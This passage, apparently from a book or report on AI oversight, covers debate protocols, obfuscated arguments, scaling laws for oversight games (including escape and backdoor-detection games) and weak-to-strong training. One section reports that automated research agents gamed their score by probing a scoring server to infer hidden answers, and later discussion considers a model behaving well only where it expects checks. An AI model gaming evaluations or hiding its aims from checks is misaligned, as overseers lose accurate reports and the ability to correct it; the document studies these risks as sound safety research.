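3. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 38, and sends g(7, y) = 10y + 14. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 24, which do add up to 38.
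4. The verifier picks another random number, say y = 4, for which the prover's formula gives 54. The verifier computes g(7, 4) directly and also gets 54.

A prover who claims that the total is 12 has to send a false formula in the first step. The verifier accepts only formulas for straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. Unless the random number falls on the crossing point, the prover must now defend a false value for a smaller sum. The same thing happens in the next round, after which the verifier computes g once and finds the mismatch. If the verifier picks each number from a million possibilities, the prover has at most a two-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. With 30 variables, the verifier needs 30 rounds instead of a billion additions.

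Around 1990, computer scientists used this technique to prove that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a large board. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, so being faster or better at search than the verifier doesn't help a prover pass off a false claim. However, an honest prover may need an enormous amount of computing to answer the verifier's questions.

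George Necula and Peter Lee applied a similar division of labour to software in the 1990s. In *proof-carrying code*, a host computer publishes a safety rule, such as a ban on reading other programs' memory, and a supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof and the host only checks each step, whereas the Linux verifier has to establish for itself that a program is safe. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the rule. But a program that filters network traffic can come with a valid proof of memory safety and still block the wrong messages.

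In all these cases, somebody has stated the claim precisely enough for a machine to check. "C equals AB" and "this program never reads outside its memory" are such claims, but "this legal advice is sound" is not.

### When the test is a person's judgement

Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. An expert could check the report by reading all the records, but that would be expensive. A proof can also use the expert's judgement as a *black box*, which takes a question and returns yes or no without the reasoning behind the answer.

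The method for long sums does not work with a black box. Its last step required the value of g at x = 7 and y = 4, although the claim concerned only zeros and ones. We can evaluate g there if it is a formula, but not if it is a lawyer's yes-or-no judgement. Guan and colleagues explain that the classical theorems fail for calculations that consult a black box, and that no method can efficiently verify all of them.

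Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way around this difficulty. One AI system defends an answer, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

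If the critic can always tell which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, this narrowing reduces an argument of 1,048,576 steps to a single step in 20 rounds. In theory, debate can settle the same broad class of problems as interactive proofs, even when the judge is a black box. But this result assumes that one debater is truthful, and a truthful debater must also be able to find the mistake.

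### Arguments whose flaws nobody can locate

Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this second requirement often fails. In tests with human debaters and judges, described in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which. Dividing a range further raises the same difficulty, so the opponent will probably dispute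 a true claim and lose.

One remedy is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) took this approach, which lets an honest debater win with a practical amount of work. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable version may be far too long to write even when the AI system's own calculation is short. For instance, if writing out the argument this way squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

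Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, called *prover-estimator* debate. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low. The prover's score rises by the size of the error if the label is right and falls by the same amount if it is wrong.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. A prover who picks one and says the estimate is too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. The estimator only has to give estimates in which the prover cannot find a reliable error, even if it cannot identify the false subclaim.

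Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, but their bound on that multiple grows quickly with the number of subclaims. If the prover makes q subclaims at a time, the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only with an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies will not change which side has the majority. But if a proof has a hundred necessary steps, a 1 per cent chance of error in each could make it certain that one of them is wrong. To avoid accepting false claims, the protocol may therefore reject correct arguments that are unstable, and the overseer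 may lose some true and valuable results.

Three of the present authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The theorem assumes that each side plays close to its best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles in tasks with checkable answers, and found that the theory's assumptions did not hold in practice.

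### Checking without a truthful debater

Debate is least reassuring when the overseer trusts neither debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for a truthful debater, but only for *robust* calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements in them change.

Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 judgements about company records and would still hold if any 5 per cent of them were changed. The prover supplies all 10,000 answers and proves formally that the conclusion follows from them. If the conclusion is false, more than 500 of the answers must differ from what the expert would have said. An expert who checks 90 at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none of them. The sample gives no such protection if the conclusion depends on one clause in one contract, because the expert would probably never see it.

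Guan and colleagues reduce the work this kind of check takes by saving a copy of the AI system's state and restoring it after each question, so the system cannot adapt an answer to questions it has already heard. In a small experiment that used an image classifier in place of the expert, the verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a calculation that would otherwise have taken 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the AI system can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset. It also covers only agreement with the expert, so if the expert is wrong about the law, the verifier will accept the same mistakes.

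### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points. But many of these gains came from settings where the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read.

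In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on little-known scientific and technological topics. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each side. People chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards, while consultancy brought no improvement. Even after the debate, people did only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing, and a judge who is wrong in 42 per cent of cases is too unreliable to decide whether important work should be approved.

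The results were less consistent when weaker AI models acted as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent. That drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate helps some judges and not others. It reports tests of five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. Debate helped these judges, who accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, and debate made no difference.

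Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a follow-up that adds mathematics problems, also reports that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. If that is right, an overseer needs some competence of its own before a critic can extend it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker judge's verdicts to train a stronger model in mathematics. Training goes beyond constraint alone, but the experiment shows what can happen when a capable system has many chances to find outputs that a weak judge will accept. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached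 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3.

The researchers also had to restrain the critic with a word limit, because in trial runs without one, the judge came to side with it on almost every problem. They could see this, and the earlier fall in accuracy, because they knew the correct answers. Without an answer key, an overseer would see only the judge's rising approval.

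### How the size of the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the capabilities of both sides. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the *Guard*, tries to stop an opponent, the *Houdini*, from defeating oversight. Each model receives a separate rating for each role, since a model may be better at one than the other. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

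p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent when it is 400 behind.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a role to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line with its general capability, and level off once more capability no longer helps. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy roughly matched this pattern. In the oversight games, the slopes of the rising lines differed considerably.

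| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's rating as general capability rises | Houdini's rating as general capability rises | Success of nested oversight at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent within a group | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
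| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column concerns *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that maximizes this product.

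Adding steps can lower the chance of success. Suppose that ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ratings, and that the final system is 400 points above the first overseer. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general capability are evenly matched, one step succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time and two steps only 5.8 per cent. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage at equal capability, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 57.7 per cent and three steps 55.7 per cent. Nesting can therefore help when the overseer already has an advantage, but not when the game is evenly matched.

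The 51.7 per cent figure for debate looks much better than the others mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games. The figure is therefore weak evidence that debate can work across a gap of this size, even though the slopes in debate favour the judge.

All four percentages also come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The models were instructed to play a role, and a system with such aims of its own might behave differently. The calculation also treats the steps of nested oversight as independent. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect, so the steep slope does not show that more capable models were better at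 deceiving the Guard.

The percentages are therefore unreliable forecasts for real systems. The experiments still give some reason to expect that oversight becomes harder as the capability gap widens, and that the overseer's chance of success depends heavily on the kind of task.

### How good a test has to be

Repeating Freivalds's check reduces the error quickly because each trial uses fresh random digits. Asking one judge the same question 20 times reduces it much less, because a judge who misunderstands an argument once will probably misunderstand it again. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that a weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but none of their methods for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges.

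A test also has to be more accurate when good outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible bridge designs are sound, and a test passes all of them along with 1 per cent of the unsound ones. It passes 99 unsound designs, so a passing design is almost as likely to be unsound as sound. If the test passed only one unsound design in a million, as 20 rounds of Freivalds's check would for wrong matrix products, it would probably pass none. A designer who looks for the cheapest design that passes may do worse than these odds suggest, because unsound designs are often cheaper to build.

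Checking can fully replace understanding only when any work that passes the test is correct. Someone checking a matrix product does not need to know how the supplier found it, because the product only has to be correct. An official can confirm that the stresses in a bridge stay within their limits without being able to design one, but someone who understands bridges has to decide which loads the calculation must include. If they leave out wind, a designer who is very good at saving steel may produce a bridge that passes the test but collapses in a storm.

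## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

An overseer can use its verdicts, such as accepting or rejecting a bridge design, to train a stronger system. The hope is that the system will learn what the overseer is trying to judge, and then judge it better than the overseer does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of people and a much larger one in place of a future system that surpasses them.

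This method is called weak-to-strong supervision. The small model is the *teacher* and the large one is the *student*. The student's advantage is mainly in skill and comes from *pretraining*, the general training on large amounts of text before training for any particular task.

### The method and its score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers train the small model on correct answers to some task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. This model becomes the teacher.
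2. The teacher labels a new set of reviews and gets some of them wrong.
3. The researchers train the student on the teacher's labels, without any correct answers.
4. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the fraction of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

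PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of the reviews right, the student gets 75 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. A small gain can produce a high score if the ceiling is close to the teacher's accuracy. With a ceiling of 62 per cent, a student at 61.5 per cent would also score 0.75, although it beat its teacher by only 1.5 percentage points.

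Researchers can calculate the PGR only because they have the correct answers. People supervising a system that surpasses them would not know the ceiling and might not know their own error rate.

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Results were weakest for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Developers use such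 predictions to train AI assistants, so this task is the most similar of the three to the supervision that people would have to provide.

Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. A chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next, helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for predicting preferences.

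### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can do better because pretraining has already given it the concept the labels are meant to convey. A large model that has processed many film reviews probably already represents the difference between favourable and unfavourable ones, so the labels only have to indicate which difference matters. In one of their tests, the largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after full training. Five yes-or-no labels contain at most 5 bits, so nearly all the information the models used must have come from pretraining or the wording of the prompt.

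The effect of a teacher's mistakes also depends on whether they are random or consistent. If a teacher mislabels 40 per cent of film reviews at random, and the student treats 100 favourable reviews as alike, there is about a 97 per cent chance that most of the labels on those reviews are correct. A student that learns one answer for all 100 will therefore usually learn the right one. But a teacher that takes all praise literally will consistently mislabel ironic reviews. The student can then learn to count words of praise as easily as it can learn to judge whether the critic liked the film, and more labels from the same teacher will only reinforce the wrong rule.

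Real teachers make both kinds of mistake. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. However, when students were much larger than their teachers, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they began to fit the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that peak requires correct answers.

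An overseer without the correct answers could still measure how often the student agrees with the teacher, but agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose the teacher gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the student disagrees with it on 25. The student gets 85 right if every disagreement corrects a mistake, but only 35 if every disagreement is a new mistake.

### When disagreement is good news

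Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identified conditions under which disagreement guarantees improvement. They studied tasks in which the answer is a number, and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the teacher's labels and the answers of the student trained on them. Their result is

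student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + remainder.

The remainder is zero if the student can represent the truth exactly, training finds the best fit to the teacher's labels over all possible inputs, and the student's possible answers form a convex set. In a convex set, any weighted average of two members is also a member.

Suppose two molecules both have a true solubility of 3, and the student represents them in the same way, so it always gives them the same number. The teacher labels them 2 and 6, so its mean squared error is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The closest the student can get to these labels is 4 for both molecules, which makes the misfit (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The student's own error is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit, 5 − 4.

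The student improves because it cannot reproduce the false difference between the two molecules. It does keep the labels' shared error of 1 too high on average. If the teacher had labelled both molecules 6, the student would have copied both labels, and the misfit and the gain would both have been zero.

The general proof treats each complete set of answers as a point in space. Training moves the student to the point in its convex set that is nearest to the teacher's labels. Since the truth also lies in that set, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. An extension of Pythagoras's theorem then gives the bound.

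The guarantee therefore depends on the student being able to represent the truth. If the molecules' true solubilities are 2 and 6, the teacher is right about both. The student still answers 4 for each and the misfit is still 4, but the student's error is now 4 and the teacher's is 0. In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, when the better model taught the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened when the larger network was the student but both networks had too little pretraining data, because the larger one then learned the poorer representation. An overseer can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers, but cannot tell from the misfit whether the student is correcting the teacher's errors or introducing its own.

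Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a more cautious bound, in which misfit adds to the possible error:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √misfit)².

For the teacher that was right about both molecules, this gives (0 + 2)² = 4, which equals the student's error. For the teacher with an error of 5, it gives an upper limit of about 17.9 on the student's error, compared with 1 under the bound of Charikar and colleagues. The difference comes from their assumptions about the student.

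The remainder can also be large in practice. Charikar and colleagues trained a large model on the labels of each of eight small ones to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fats. The best resulting student had an error of 1.071, while its teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.897, so the remainder was at least 0.174. The teacher with the smallest difference between error and misfit produced the best student, but choosing a teacher this way requires knowing each teacher's true error.

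Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) later extended the result to classification tasks in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convex-set requirement and gives an explicit formula for the remainder, but it too guarantees a gain only if the remainder is small enough.

### How labels draw out what the student already has

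The misfit bound takes the student's representation as given. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses how training finds the right concept within that representation. In its model, a task corresponds to one direction in a space with d dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a region with only s dimensions, but has not identified the direction. The teacher is a small network specialised in the task, and its direction is already nearly right. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the region, the teacher scores them, and training adjusts the student after each score.

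Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of scores needed grows roughly as s^1.5 and hardly depends on d. In their simulation, s is 128 and d is 1,024, so s^1.5 is about 1,450. If pretraining had not narrowed the search at all, s would equal d, and s^1.5 would be about 32,800.

The simulation also tracked a related task that the student had already learned. After weak-to-strong training, many units for the new task had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect, and the units for the old task kept their alignment. Ordinary training on correct answers, with inputs from the whole space, instead shifted units for the old task towards the new one, erasing part of what the student had learned.

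This theory supports the idea that labels select knowledge instead of supplying it. It does not explain how a student overtakes its teacher at the task itself, because the teacher's errors limit the accuracy it guarantees. In this model, the student surpasses the teacher by learning the task while keeping other abilities the teacher never had. The proof also covers only small two-layer networks and assumes pretraining has already found the right region. That assumption is plausible for film reviews, which are common in training text, but less certain for a judgement nobody can yet make well.

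### Automated researchers and the gaming of the score

In 2023, researchers devised and tested each method themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did this work, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

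Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

Several of their methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One, which scored 0.78, used several different wordings to obtain the student's preference for each pair of replies before any training. It used these preferences to estimate when the teacher was likely to be wrong, and corrected the labels before training on them. Another, which scored 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that gave consistent answers when the two replies were swapped. It then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with this pattern.

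The comparison with the human researchers somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The agents worked far more hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions. Results on other tasks are a better check. The agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the student worse at coding.

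Some agents raised their score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), without solving the problem. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, but a server returned the PGR for every set of predictions an agent submitted. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit the set and infer the correct answer from whether the PGR rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In coding, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs on tests.

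Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser limits they budgeted their submissions more carefully. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used the tricks.

The agents were themselves capable subsystems working within limits, and the limits failed in the same way as the hospital's drug list. Every submission was allowed, but a series of submissions revealed what the researchers had meant to withhold. The researchers caught this because they could still understand the agents' methods, and Wen and colleagues expect those methods to become harder to understand. In early trials, agents that were controlled more tightly, by having to follow a fixed sequence of steps, also did worse than agents that chose their own steps.

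Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the detailed report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which scored 0.78. Other methods scored higher, and the trial does not show that they would fail too. The disappointing result fits the theory, because Sonnet 4's measured preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their measurement was at fault, since they had asked only for a one-letter choice between A and B.

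### When weak labels make the student worse

A teacher may have to label data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and used it to label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. A larger model trained on these labels was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 kinds.

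They also tested images from new places and times. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a PGR calculated from those figures.

| Images | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Student with three teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 0.61 | 67.9 |
| Wild animals at new camera sites | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 | 0.06 | 52.8 |
| Tissue samples from new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 0.03 | 73.7 |
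| Satellite images from new periods | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 | −0.01 | 29.5 |

The high ceilings show that the students had plenty of unused ability. With correct labels, the student would have been twice as accurate on the animal images.

The last column gives results for a remedy in which the student first learns from images on which three teachers agree, and training then adjusts how much weight each teacher's labels receive. The most accurate teacher usually ends up with the most weight, even though training never uses the true labels. But on the three shifted sets, the remedy recovers only about 16 per cent of the gap on average.

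Shift is not always so damaging. One teacher learned to judge which replies are helpful but then labelled replies for harmlessness. Its student recovered 22 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent without the shift. But the shifted case had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the damage.

A weak model can also learn misleading associations from its training data. In one collection of bird photographs, waterbirds appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land in all but 5 per cent of the training images, so a weak classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the share of such exceptions differs between the teacher's training data and the student's.

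Let t be the share of exceptions in the teacher's data and u the share in the student's, and let half of the test images be exceptions. In a simple case of their theory, with plentiful labels and a student that represents backgrounds quite differently from the teacher, the teacher's error from the association is proportional to (½ − t)² and the student's to (u − t)². If t and u are both 0.4, the student avoids this error completely. If t is 0.4 and u is 0.1, the student's error from this source is nine times the teacher's, and more labels will not reduce it. The student learns roughly an average of the teacher's errors on the two groups, and those errors tend to offset each other in the mixture the teacher learned from but not in a different one.

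Experiments with four sets of images broadly agreed with the theory. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, training the student on a more balanced set of images made it less accurate. Liu and colleagues partly remedied this by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

A model's confidence is useful only when it goes with accuracy. Osooli and colleagues looked for cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is unsure. They trained strong models on weak models' preferences between chatbot replies, using four combinations of supervised and reinforcement learning and two sets of human preferences. They then calculated each model's confidence, from 0 to 1, in the reply that people had preferred. With a threshold of 0.1, a case counts if the strong model's confidence is below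 0.4 and the weak model's is between 0.4 and 0.6. The measure is the share of the strong model's errors that meet these conditions, so 50 out of 200 errors would give 25 per cent.

The variance of the strong model's scores was more strongly associated with this measure than any other statistic they compared, and they suggest using it as an early warning. They call such cases "blind-spot deception", but the measure detects confident mistakes, which a model can make without trying to deceive anyone. The mistakes are still dangerous for an overseer, who is most likely to rely on a stronger model's confidence when unsure of the answer.

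### What this says about control, and about a student with its own aims

Like other training, weak-to-strong supervision changes the subsystem, so it is not constraint alone. It also doesn't limit what the student can do afterwards, so something else has to stop any harmful answer the student produces. Of the three premises, the method is meant to make direction true, but it does not help make enforcement true.

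It does show that a less capable layer can steer a more capable system with surprisingly poor information, provided the system already contains the right concept. Suppose pretraining has left 1,024 equally plausible concepts that the labels might refer to. Picking one out takes 10 bits. A yes-or-no label that is right 60 per cent of the time, with random errors, carries at most about 0.029 bits, so in principle about 345 labels could be enough. But if the errors are systematic and match one of the other 1,023 concepts better than the intended one, even a million labels will point to the wrong concept. The layer can therefore be wrong often, as long as its errors don't form a pattern that the system can learn.

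The students in these experiments had no known aims that conflicted with the training. Most were pretrained models that researchers then trained on narrow tasks. The PGR measures how much of a student's ability appears in its answers to test questions, not what the student would do if it had something to gain.

Burns and colleagues describe a failure that could occur even if the model has no hostile aims. A future model may represent people so well that predicting what a supervisor would say is as easy for it as answering the question. The two strategies give different answers only where the supervisor is wrong, and there imitating the supervisor fits the labels better, so training favours it. A small model's mistakes may be unusually hard for today's student models to imitate, and the students' pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well. Burns and colleagues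 warn that both could make their results look better than those of a real attempt to supervise a superhuman system.

A student with aims of its own could give the intended answers wherever it expected someone to check them and different answers elsewhere. If it recognised the labelled examples as checks, it would answer them as an honest student would, and training on the labels would not favour the honest student. The method's gains also come from letting the student depart from the teacher. Rewarding confident disagreement, as Burns and colleagues did, gives a dishonest student the same freedom. In the delegation model, the manager could safely leave most decisions to a surgeon whose aims were close to the hospital's. Here the training is supposed to bring the aims close, and the overseer cannot use the teacher's labels to confirm that it has.

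Weak labels might help give a system the right aims if training starts before its aims are settled, but the evidence for this is thin. The student may represent what people want as clearly as it represents whether a critic liked a film, and weak labels could then help make that concept its aim. However, simple training on weak labels did worst at predicting people's preferences, the nearest of these tasks to learning what people want. The automated researchers' methods did far better with a small student, but the one that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model brought no clear gain. Predicting what people want also doesn't make a system pursue it. A fraudster, for example, can understand a victim's wishes without serving them. A more direct test would be to give a student a concealed aim, train it on weak labels, and then check whether the aim survived, using correct answers that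 the teacher never had.

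## Rules for expert officials and banks

Governments have long relied on subordinates who know more than their superiors and may have aims of their own. A new minister of agriculture may never have worked on a farm, while the officials have often spent their whole careers in the department. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. Even an absolute king was in this position. According to Weber, when Frederick the Great ordered the abolition of serfdom in Prussia, his officials treated the orders as an amateur's passing idea and ignored them.

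Weber traced the power of officials to their technical training and their knowledge of the office's files, which they could keep secret. A minister can hire an outside engineer to match the training, but nobody outside the department knows the files. In 1918 Weber therefore recommended giving the German parliament the right to hold inquiries and question officials. This right narrows the gap in information without limiting what officials may do, and it works only if members of parliament have the time and ability to ask good questions.

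### Procedures and complaints

Later political scientists looked for methods that demand less of politicians. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that a legislature that doesn't know which decision is right can still influence an agency by setting in advance the procedure it must follow. US agencies, for example, generally have to announce a proposed rule, accept public comments and give reasons for the final version. If the agency skips a step, people harmed by the rule can ask a court to overturn it. Legislators therefore learn what the agency plans, and who objects, while there is still time to intervene.

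A procedure can also favour one outcome over another, most simply through the burden of proof. To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company has to show that the medicine is safe and effective. But under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

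Legislators needed no chemistry to write either rule. Each rule sets the outcome when there is no proof either way, so a medicine stays off the market under the same doubt that lets a chemical stay on it. Like engineers choosing a safe fallback for a machine, the legislators only had to know which mistake they would rather make. But every close case then goes the same way, even when an expert could have told them that the other mistake would be worse.

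Procedures do not always help the people a legislature wants to help. Congress reformed the way Medicare pays doctors partly to shift money from specialists to general practitioners. In a 1998 study of the comments doctors sent to the agency in charge, Steven Balla found that the agency was no more responsive to the doctors Congress had meant to benefit than to other doctors.

McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had earlier explained why the US Congress seemed to inspect its agencies so little. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) compared constant inspection to police patrols and complaints to fire alarms. A legislature that relies on alarms gives citizens and interest groups access to information and a right to object or sue, then acts mainly when somebody complains. This is less work for legislators because other people do the watching.

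Complaints can help a committee find more of an agency's wrong decisions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 licensing decisions a year, 100 of them wrong. A committee that examines 545 decisions at random will find five or six of the wrong ones. Now suppose that people complain about half of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones. The committee receives 545 complaints, 50 of them justified. By examining those cases it finds 50 wrong decisions, about nine times as many for the same effort.

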